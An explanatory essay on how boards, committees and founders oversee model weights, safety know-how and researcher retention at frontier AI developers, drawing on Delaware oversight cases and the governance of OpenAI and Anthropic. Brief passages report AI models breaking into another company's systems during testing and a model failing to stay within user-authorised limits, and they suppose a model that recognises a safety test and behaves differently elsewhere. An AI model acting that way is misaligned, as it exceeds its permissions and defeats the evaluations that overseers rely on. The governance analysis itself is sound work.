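# How boards oversee model weights, safety know-how and researcher retention at frontier AI developers

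## The assets, how they are lost, and what a board can see

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. They depend on three assets that are hard to measure: model weights, safety know-how and researchers. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Safety know-how is the knowledge needed to test, monitor and secure models, and to align them, which roughly means making them act as their developers intend. Researchers hold much of this knowledge in their heads.

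In law, the company's board of directors is responsible for overseeing these assets. In practice, the job could be done by an independent committee of the board, the founders and managers, the employees, or outsiders with legal powers, such as regulators. Whoever does it must first find out that something has been lost, which is harder with these assets than with goods in a warehouse or money in a bank account.

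### Three kinds of loss

A thief steals weights by copying them. Security people call this exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of weights or other secrets out of a developer's systems. The thief may be an outside hacker or an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or supplier who misuses legitimate access. The owner still has the original file and the model keeps serving customers, so whether anybody notices depends on whether the company logs large data transfers and whether someone reads the logs. The owner can't really undo the loss, since recovering one copy doesn't show that no others exist.

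The attack on SolarWinds, which sells software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer systems, suggests how long an intruder can go undetected. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) recounts shareholders' allegations that as early as January 2019, Russian hackers got into the environment where SolarWinds builds its software. The company discovered the attack in December 2020. By then the hackers had hidden malicious code in routine updates, and the attack had affected up to 18,000 customers.

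A researcher's departure is the easiest loss to see, because the company knows the date. It may not be a loss to the world, since a safety researcher who moves to a rival, a university or a government institute may do better work there. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how OpenAI came close to losing most of its staff in November 2023. After its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly 670 of some 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. If they had left, OpenAI would still have had its weights, but almost no one who knew how to work on them.

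A company can lose know-how while its headcount stays level. Much of this know-how is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully write it down and pass it on mainly by working together. Suppose a team of 20 people tests models for dangerous abilities, and over two years eight leave and the company hires eight others. Headcount is still 20, and retention, the share of the original group still employed after the period, is 60%. Neither figure shows whether the eight leavers include the two people who built the test environment and knew which of its results to distrust. If they do, the tests still run, but nobody remaining can tell a real warning from a fault in the setup. A company can also lose know-how without any resignations, when managers move safety staff to product work and their skills fall out of use.

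A board would need different evidence for each asset. Access logs are relevant to the weights, and personnel records to the researchers. To assess know-how, someone would have to check what the current team can still do, which few companies of any kind routinely measure.

### What the accounts leave out

Directors can learn little about these assets from the company's accounts, their usual source. US accounting rules require a company to expense most of its own research costs, including salaries, in the period it incurs them, so those costs leave no asset on the balance sheet. The main exceptions are some software costs and assets that a company buys. If one developer bought another, the buyer would record the acquired models at an estimated value, but it would not list the researchers as a separate asset. It would include their value in goodwill, the part of the purchase price that accountants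 cannot assign to anything else.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, disclosed its finances to outsiders. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. It spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure over the half-year. People familiar with the matter expected a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, and the cash and short-term investments make up less than a tenth of that. The weights, the know-how and the staff account for some of the remainder, as do customers, contracts, the brand and hopes of future profit, but outsiders cannot work out from the accounts how much each contributes.

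Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, most of which had nothing to do with money going out of the door. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it down to the rising value of the company's stock, which forced a revaluation of notes that it had issued to investors. A gain in the company's worth thus produced an enormous recorded loss. A thief who copied its best model on the last day of June would have produced no entry at all, at least until Anthropic paid for an investigation or began to lose customers. Accountants can write down an asset only if it is on the books to begin with. (Securities law may separately oblige a listed company to tell investors about a serious theft.)

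### How a warning reaches a director

The board is the group of people with final authority over a company. Many American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where the corporate statute gives directors authority over all the business and affairs of the corporation. Laster (2023) wrote in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that "the buck stops with the board". Directors act together by vote, and most have other jobs. According to Fan and Nguyen, the board of a typical start-up hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and the budget, and gives guidance on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. In a start-up funded by venture capital, investors often hold some of the board seats and most of the votes that elect the other directors.

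Managers (lawyers call the senior ones officers) run the company full time. They have the passwords and the staff, and they attend the daily meetings. A director sees the company through papers and presentations from managers.

A full board has little time, so it hands some subjects to committees. A committee is a few directors with a written charter that sets out what they must examine. It can question managers at length, seek outside advice if the charter allows, and report to the other directors. OpenAI has a committee for safety and security.

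Suppose an engineer at a developer notices an odd transfer of data. She has to decide that it matters and tell her manager, who has to decide that it is more than a logging fault and tell an executive. The executive decides whether to tell the committee, and in what words, and the committee decides whether to tell the full board. If 80% (an invented figure) of warnings got through each of these four handovers, about 41 in every 100 would reach the board. Real filtering is worse in one respect, because it isn't random. People hold back warnings that are ambiguous, that reflect badly on them, or that their superior has already said he does not want to hear.

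Delaware court cases include warnings that stopped at nearly every step on the way to the board. According to shareholders of SolarWinds, a cybersecurity strategist gave executives a presentation on security failings in 2017 and resigned that year, complaining in an email to the chief marketing officer that the company had not made the changes he had asked for. In November 2019 an outsider wrote to tell the information technology team that the company was using the password "solarwinds123". The shareholders did not allege that either message reached the board or its committees.

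Information can also fail to get from managers to the board. Blue Bell, a large American ice cream maker, had to recall all of its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria bacteria that killed three people. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's case brief *Marchand v. Barnhill*, and the shareholder who sued said that the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them. According to a commentary on JD Supra, managers did report to the board on "operational issues", but they decided for themselves whether those reports covered food safety.

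McDonald's shareholders alleged that the company's human resources department ignored complaints of sexual harassment and that employees feared retaliation if they complained. Those complaints went through a department headed by David Fairhurst, who was himself among the alleged harassers.

Directors sometimes come to distrust their chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the company said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". That was the directors' side of a bitter dispute, and Altman was chief executive again within days. Still, the episode shows how much a board depends on its chief executive for information.

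### The duty of oversight

Delaware judges have set out what directors must do about such risks in a series of derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The first was *Caremark* in 1996, which involved a health-care company in trouble with the authorities over payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them the information they need. He also made a lack of good faith a necessary condition of their liability. Lawyers have since called suits over failed oversight Caremark claims.

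The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit over failures at the bank holding company AmSouth. Directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, including the warnings ("red flags") it produces. The AmSouth directors had done neither. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), employees had failed to do their jobs, and perhaps to report problems upward, but no red flag had reached the board, and the court saw no ground for holding the directors personally liable for what their employees had kept from them.

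The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) limited how far this protects directors who don't know about a problem. The directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, argued that the company had complied with food regulations and that managers had reported to them on operations. The court found this insufficient. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes its observation that complying with regulations did not imply that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. Because ice cream was Blue Bell's only product, food safety was "mission critical", and directors had to make an effort to hear about it, though the effort need not succeed. As the law firm Skadden (2019) reports the standard, the board must try to put a reasonable system in place at its own level.

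*Marchand* is the case that a director of an AI company has most reason to read. It suggests that a board should set a schedule for hearing about the risks on which the business depends, rather than leave managers to choose what to report. The decision let a shareholder's suit go forward but did not find that anyone had acted in bad faith.

The SolarWinds case in 2022 made it clearer how far this extends to stolen data. After the company went public in October 2018, two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. Managers briefed one of them in February 2019. That committee amended its charter in April to name data security as a major risk and tentatively scheduled another discussion for January 2020, which never took place. In the 26 months before the attack, neither committee reported to the full board on cybersecurity, and the full board never discussed it. The share price fell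 by almost 40% after the attack became public.

The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for companies that provide services online and called the committees' conduct "far from ideal", but it dismissed the suit. The committees existed and functioned, and one had met to discuss cybersecurity. The court did not consider poor reporting between a committee and the board to be an utter failure to try, and nobody had shown that the directors knew of a particular threat and did nothing. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal the following year.

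According to the opinion, successful oversight claims have nearly always concerned a company that broke the law itself, as when a board failed to monitor compliance with food or aircraft safety rules. SolarWinds was the victim of somebody else's crime, and the cybersecurity guidance its shareholders cited, from the securities regulator and the New York Stock Exchange, did not require it to adopt any particular defences. The court did not decide whether directors can be liable at all for failing to monitor a pure business risk, which remains an open question in Delaware. A developer whose weights were stolen would be in much the same position as SolarWinds, unless a statute had obliged it to protect them.

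These claims rarely succeed because they require proof of bad faith. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and such clauses are very common. The clauses cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a shareholder who wants damages has to prove one of those, which means showing that directors knew they were failing in their duty and were not simply inattentive.

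A lawsuit on the company's behalf belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to sue without the board's approval must first give specific facts from which a judge could conclude that at least half of the directors are unfit to make that decision. The shareholder must do this before any trial and mostly without access to internal documents. In the SolarWinds case, the shareholders argued that eight of the eleven directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, but they did not get past this stage.

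The law makes it hard to hold directors liable because judges who look back at a disaster struggle to tell a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly, and because directors who could lose their savings over every misjudged risk might refuse to serve or to take any risks. As a result, a board can do its job poorly for years without legal consequence.

The law firm Goodwin (2023) describes the January 2023 ruling in *McDonald's* as the first in Delaware to hold expressly that officers, as well as directors, owe the duty of oversight. Laster, the judge, reasoned that a board can hear only what officers pass on. Officers must therefore try in good faith to set up systems that bring them information, and they must deal with red flags in their own area or report them upward. An officer who learns that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it falls outside their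 area. At a frontier developer, the duty would seem to cover the head of security and the head of safety research, though no such case has yet come before a court.

The ruling has less practical effect than it seems to. In March 2023 the same judge dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors. The claim against Fairhurst, an officer, was valid, but it then failed too, because the shareholders' only ground for going around the board had been that the directors were themselves at risk of liability. Laster (2023), in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, described that route as "closed".

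Mayer Brown reads the March ruling to mean that board oversight covers all of a company's risks, including those not central to the business. On that reading, a board cannot treat the loss of researchers or know-how as outside its remit. But a researcher who resigns breaks no law, and neither does a manager who moves a safety team to other work. Decisions about whom to hire, pay and promote are clear examples of business judgment. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives directors hardly any reason to monitor retention or safety know-how. It does give them a reason to set up a committee and hold briefings on the weights, though judging by the facts in SolarWinds, the briefings need not be frequent.

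### Public benefit corporations and charities

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profit, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Directors of such a company still have the ordinary duty of oversight, but they have more discretion. They can defend spending heavily on security, or delaying a model to keep a safety team intact, even if the choice costs shareholders money.

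Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Delaware's statute gives no such right to the people whom the company affects, however badly a stolen model might hurt them. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be worth $30 billion, but Anthropic's planned Nasdaq listing would lower the threshold to $2 million, which a single early employee might own in shares. Even then, such a suit would pose little risk to directors who made an informed decision in which they had no personal interest. Who sits on the board matters more. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the directors, though Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

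OpenAI's safety and security committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. As a charity, the Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. State attorneys general enforce those duties on the public's behalf. They can demand documents, sue over a breach, and object to a transaction that would divert charitable assets. They do not need to own shares or ask the board's permission first, so they avoid the procedural obstacle that defeated the SolarWinds suit. But one office supervises every charity in the state. It is likely to act when a merger or a scandal draws its attention, but a slow decline in a research team would probably escape its attention.

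### Who may see the records

A director has a broad right to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the position, and can go to court if managers refuse, though few ever need to. But a director has to know what to ask for, and one who has never heard of an unexplained data transfer will not request the logs for that night. Delaware also allows directors to rely in good faith on what officers tell them, which makes the job possible for people who attend a few meetings a year but also gives them an excuse not to investigate.

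Shareholders have a narrower right to inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute. They must state a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and a company that objects can make them prove it at trial. McDonald's won such a trial in 2021 against a shareholder who had sought documents on the chief executive's departure and the company's efforts against harassment, according to *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, written by Ross Aronstam & Moritz for the defence.

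Oversight suits depend on shareholders' right to inspect company records. The Blue Bell shareholder had obtained the board's minutes, so he could allege that the directors had never discussed listeria. Companies do not always hand over everything. SolarWinds left out minutes that showed a committee discussing cybersecurity in April 2020 and produced them only after the shareholders had filed their complaint, although those minutes would have helped the directors.

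In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The amended section 220 ordinarily limits them to the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors for those meetings, recent annual financial statements, and a few other formal documents. Shareholders mostly cannot get emails and internal reports. A court can order more if the company did not keep proper minutes, or if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

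The change makes it harder to trace a warning that reached managers but not the board. The Blue Bell suit rested on the facts that managers had the listeria reports and that the board's minutes did not mention them. A shareholder of an AI developer could still use formal documents to show that the minutes did not mention a warning. To show that managers had received one, such as an engineer's memo about a suspicious transfer or a team leader's note that nobody was left who understood a safety test, the shareholder would probably need an employee willing to talk or a regulator with the power to demand the file.

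## The case for an independent board committee that can stop work

A developer could get more warnings to its board by giving a few directors the job of looking for them. These directors would hold no operating role and would form a committee with its own staff, its own right to information and the power to order managers to stop work. Supporters argue that only directors without an operating role can weigh safety fairly against revenue, and that a committee makes the job manageable for people who have other work.

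### Why outsiders, and why a power to stop

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and its head of security wants to delay the launch by six weeks to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. The chief executive can estimate the lost sales and knows that a rival may launch first, and investors will ask about both. The weights may never be stolen, and if they are, much of the harm will fall on people outside the company. Some chief executives would still wait. The delay is easier for an outside director to accept, because they have promised nobody a launch date and earn no bonus on the quarter's sales.

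The power to stop work matters because a board's usual power, dismissing the chief executive, is too drastic for most disagreements. OpenAI's directors used it in November 2023, but had to reverse the decision within days because staff threatened to leave. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worry about AI safety, so the episode didn't test a safety veto. Still, a director who thinks a model needs another month of testing would not fire anyone over it. Directors might use a power to hold back a single release, and employees are unlikely to resign over a month's delay.

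### A mandatory committee and an internal auditor

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require an AI safety committee at every AI start-up. Their model is the audit committee that American public companies must have, in which independent directors oversee the financial statements, approve the outside auditors' work in advance and run a procedure for complaints about accounting. The safety committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and the private sector. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits, and consult experts inside and outside the company. Because everyone in venture capital seems to know everyone else, they suggest that the industry's trade association publish a list of researchers willing to serve.

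They admit that this would cost start-ups money, but think the expense bearable. Their main evidence that existing arrangements fail is a run of resignations at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left in May 2024, after several other employees who had worked on safety or spoken out about it had left. The resignations are good evidence of unhappiness, but weaker evidence that a committee would have kept anybody, particularly this one, which would make recommendations to the full board and could not itself stop a release.

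Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, starts from a different weakness: directors mostly hear about risks from the people whose work they are judging. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he proposes that developers employ internal auditors who report to the board on whether the company's controls work as managers claim. In the scheme he borrows from the auditing profession, engineers manage the risks of the models they build, risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge the engineers, and internal auditors examine both groups.

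Directors might read in a board paper that the company logs every large transfer of weights. An auditor could check this by picking 50 transfers from the network records and looking for each in the log. She could also copy a dummy file as large as the weights at two in the morning and see whether anyone calls. The committee would then hear about the control from someone who had tested it.

Schuett would also have the auditors take reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can gain influence over them, and that they help only if they can recognize bad practices. That last condition is hard to meet for safety know-how, because an auditor would need to know nearly as much as a team does to judge whether the team still understands its own tests.

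### How OpenAI's committee got its power

The working example closest to this model is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which started out much weaker. The board formed it in May 2024, the same month Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was to review the company's safeguards over 90 days. Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions, and Fortune (2024) expected his role to draw scrutiny.

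The board rebuilt the committee in September 2024. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who commanded US Cyber Command. According to The Decoder, senior managers were to brief the committee on the evaluations of major new models. OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would keep receiving reports on later models before and after their release.

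In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the change in court but agreed not to, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out California's conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones.

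Under these terms the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these issues the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests.

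Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. He told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and he named the security of model weights as one of its concerns (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent).

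Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, called the outcome of the company's restructuring a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

The approval right and the power to halt have different effects when the committee does nothing. A release that needs approval waits while the committee is still reading the papers, but one that the committee can only halt goes ahead unless a member spots a problem in time. The memorandum includes both powers and ties the approval right to "current practice", which it does not describe. In a later review of how OpenAI has kept to the terms, Not For Private Gain (2026) complain that the company has revealed nothing about the contract and has not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". One of the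 organizations behind the review has filed a class action against OpenAI, so the reviewers are not neutral, but anyone can check whether the contract is public.

The terms also mention halting a release, but not a training run or an internal test. The committee oversees the development of models, and a generous reading of its power to reduce risks might let it halt either. This matters in practice for the weights because they exist well before launch, and a thief who copies them then has a working model. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing, so a power to halt releases would not have applied.

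The committee has no stated role in hiring researchers, paying them or moving them between teams. The memorandum assigns pay to a compensation committee of the company's board. But before it clears a model, a safety committee could ask whether the people who designed the tests are still at the company to interpret the results.

The attorneys general kept little control over the safety committee's future. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need consent. The memorandum requires members of a separate mission and strategy committee to be available to that office twice a year, and senior managers of the company to be available every quarter, but it has no such requirement for the safety committee.

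### Paul Christiano's appointment

Both states gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later advised the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he is a director of the Foundation, a member of its safety committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards.

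Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. California's wording differs slightly, requiring one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025 and who would have to leave the company's board. The aim was presumably to give Kolter an ally with no vote on the company's board, and Christiano is one who can follow a technical argument about a model in detail.

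### Who decides first

As Stokel-Walker describes OpenAI's process, the committee can intervene after managers have decided. The company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities such as skill at hacking, sets the levels at which it must add safeguards. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone standing in for him, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

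Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so the framework omits the committee's power to stop a deployment. It also points out that OpenAI classed its Astra model as having critical hacking ability before writing the safeguards the framework promises for that level. A committee reviewing Astra would therefore have had no agreed standard to hold managers to, and would have had to decide for itself what was enough. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

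In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, and the company says it will keep using both. The campaigners consider the newer document weaker, partly because it does not give the Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

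For well over a year outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He answered in May 2026 while testifying in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay. He said that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for an answer had delayed the model. He also testified that the company had not pushed back.

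Kolter's court testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, but it gives few details. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what managers changed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept. A dispute in which Altman wanted to launch and the committee refused would settle the matter, but none has become public.

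OpenAI slowed itself down twice in the following months. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company would delay work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required. In late September it withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorized. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traces the decision to worries among the company's researchers. Neither account of the September decision mentions the committee.

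Managers may have acted because they expected the committee to refuse, in which case its influence would not be visible. But people with operating roles appear to have given up revenue for safety, which counts against the claim that only outside directors can do so. The circumstances were unusual, however. OpenAI announced the September decision the day before AI executives were due to meet the president, after a summer of embarrassing incidents, and releasing the model might have hurt the company more than holding it back. An outside committee would be most useful when the company is under less pressure to hold a model back.

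### Anthropic's committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, according to a Reuters report on the company's prospectus carried by KSL. Neither is a manager at Anthropic. The committee would still fail Fan and Nguyen's tests of size and expertise, because it has too few members and no AI safety researcher. Narasimhan does come from an industry in which companies must test a product and get a regulator's approval before selling it.

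The report lists the committee's members but not its remit. On paper, OpenAI's agreement with California settles whether OpenAI's committee can halt a release and whether its chair sees the same information as the company's directors. Both questions remain open for Anthropic's committee. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

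Anthropic's full board could still stop a release by an ordinary vote. The trust that protects Anthropic's mission can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, so its appointees could win that vote. But they would first have to learn that a release might need to be stopped, and a committee's job is to find that out.

### The promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan agreed with the White House. Duball outlines the plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff who oversee them enough power to keep the models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to submit to independent audits and to have an independent board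 committee review internal reports on how the controls are progressing.

This committee reads reports, and Duball's account mentions no power to halt a release. The account also leaves unclear whether the committee or the managers would choose the outside auditor, who might be reluctant to offend whoever renews the contract. The government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and a company would not break any law merely by ignoring it.

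The promise could still have a legal side effect. When managers give a board committee a written report for a meeting, the report joins the formal board materials, which shareholders of a Delaware company can still ask to inspect. An executive who reports that a control is failing therefore leaves a record that a judge may read years later, and some executives will respond by writing less down. The inspection right would not apply to OpenAI's committee, which belongs to a charity without shareholders.

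### Evidence from banks

AI developers are too few and too young for anyone to compare those with strong committees to those without, but banks have been around longer. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored each one yearly on the strength and independence of its risk management. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often and included someone with experience in finance.

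They then measured tail risk as the average return on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. Companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. Those that had scored well before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better.

The result is encouraging, but a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer deserves less of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. Most of the score also depends on the risk officer, who is a full-time executive. The study therefore supports a board committee as one part of a system, but does not show what a committee of outsiders achieves alone.

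The finding is even harder to apply to AI. Share prices reflect what shareholders lose, but a stolen model could mostly harm other people. Banks also have decades of data on bad loans and government examiners who inspect their books, while a developer's risk officer would have only a handful of incidents to learn from. The lesson that seems most likely to carry over is the value of a senior person who has the standing to contradict the chief executive and who speaks to the directors often.

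### Overlapping boards, part-time directors and managers' papers

In late 2025 the three members of OpenAI's committee other than Kolter also sat on the company's board. If they still do, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano three to two. A director with both roles may approve a budget that assumes a spring launch and then have to judge, without considering the money, whether the model is ready for spring. The law specifies which interests she must ignore, but she still knows what the budget assumes. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

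Overlap has one advantage: a director who sits on the company's board learns early what it plans to build. Separate seats also would not remove the financial conflict of interest. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring according to KPBS (2025), so even Kolter and Christiano are responsible for a charity that gains when OpenAI's value rises. OpenAI did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence. The Foundation's board, which includes Altman, also decides how much authority the committee has. Still, a committee on which most members have no seat on the company's board would be a clear improvement, and would take only two more appointments if nobody left.

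Directors' part-time status is a less serious objection than it looks, because audit committees are part-time too and manage by having accountants do the checking. Kolter's testimony suggests how a safety committee can do something similar. Its members asked for data, and the release waited until they had it. They did not have to find the flaw in a model themselves. This works only if the release does wait, so it matters whether the committee has a true approval right. Part-time directors are no use during an emergency, such as a copy of the weights leaving the company's network on a Saturday night. The most they can do is decide beforehand which employee may shut the systems down without asking anybody.

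The strongest of the three objections is that managers prepare the board's papers. Kolter's right to information is mostly a right to see what the company's directors see, so if an executive leaves a suspicious transfer out of those papers, it will be missing from Kolter's copy too. The committee does meet people from the safety and security teams, which gives a worried engineer some chance to speak up, but those people also report to managers.

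Schuett's internal auditors would be one remedy, and giving the committee its own staff would be another. OpenAI's agreement with California allows for both. The company must lend the Foundation, free of charge, any employees and technology the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone at the Foundation works full time on overseeing the company, although the Foundation has hired people to give money away. It also quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testifying in the Musk case that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". For oversight, the Foundation would do better to hire its own people than to borrow the company's, because a borrowed engineer would have to go back to the company and might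 end up working for the managers whose controls she had criticized.

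## The case for control by founders and managers

Supporters of founder control would leave oversight to founders and managers, because a committee of outsiders has to ask them for facts they already know. Supporters argue that the people who built the models know best where the weights are and which safety tests to trust, and can act without calling a meeting. They also say that researchers join a company, and stay, because of its leaders.

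### Why builders might be the best guards

Suppose a test suggests that a new model never tries to bypass its restrictions. A founder who has trained models for ten years may suspect that the model recognized the test and would act differently elsewhere. A director who runs a drug company would probably accept the result. Several of Anthropic's founders still work closely with the models. In late 2025 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, oversaw the development of the company's core models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

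Anthropic argued for founder control in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, calling its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted by KSL).

Supporters also worry about what ordinary shareholders would do to a cautious company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives two examples of Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and it never built image or video generators because it wanted the computing power for research and safety. But the founders made both choices before they had any extra votes, so the examples show that they will sometimes give up revenue, but not that they need control to do it.

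Independent boards can also do damage. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old nonprofit board with the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. After Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, which could not easily remove the directors responsible. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, called it "an ill-considered arrangement". Unilever's complaint was about lost money, though, and an effective safety board would sometimes cost the owner money too.

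### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
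| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If the founders cannot form a majority, Founder LLC's votes generally split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore doesn't control the company alone.

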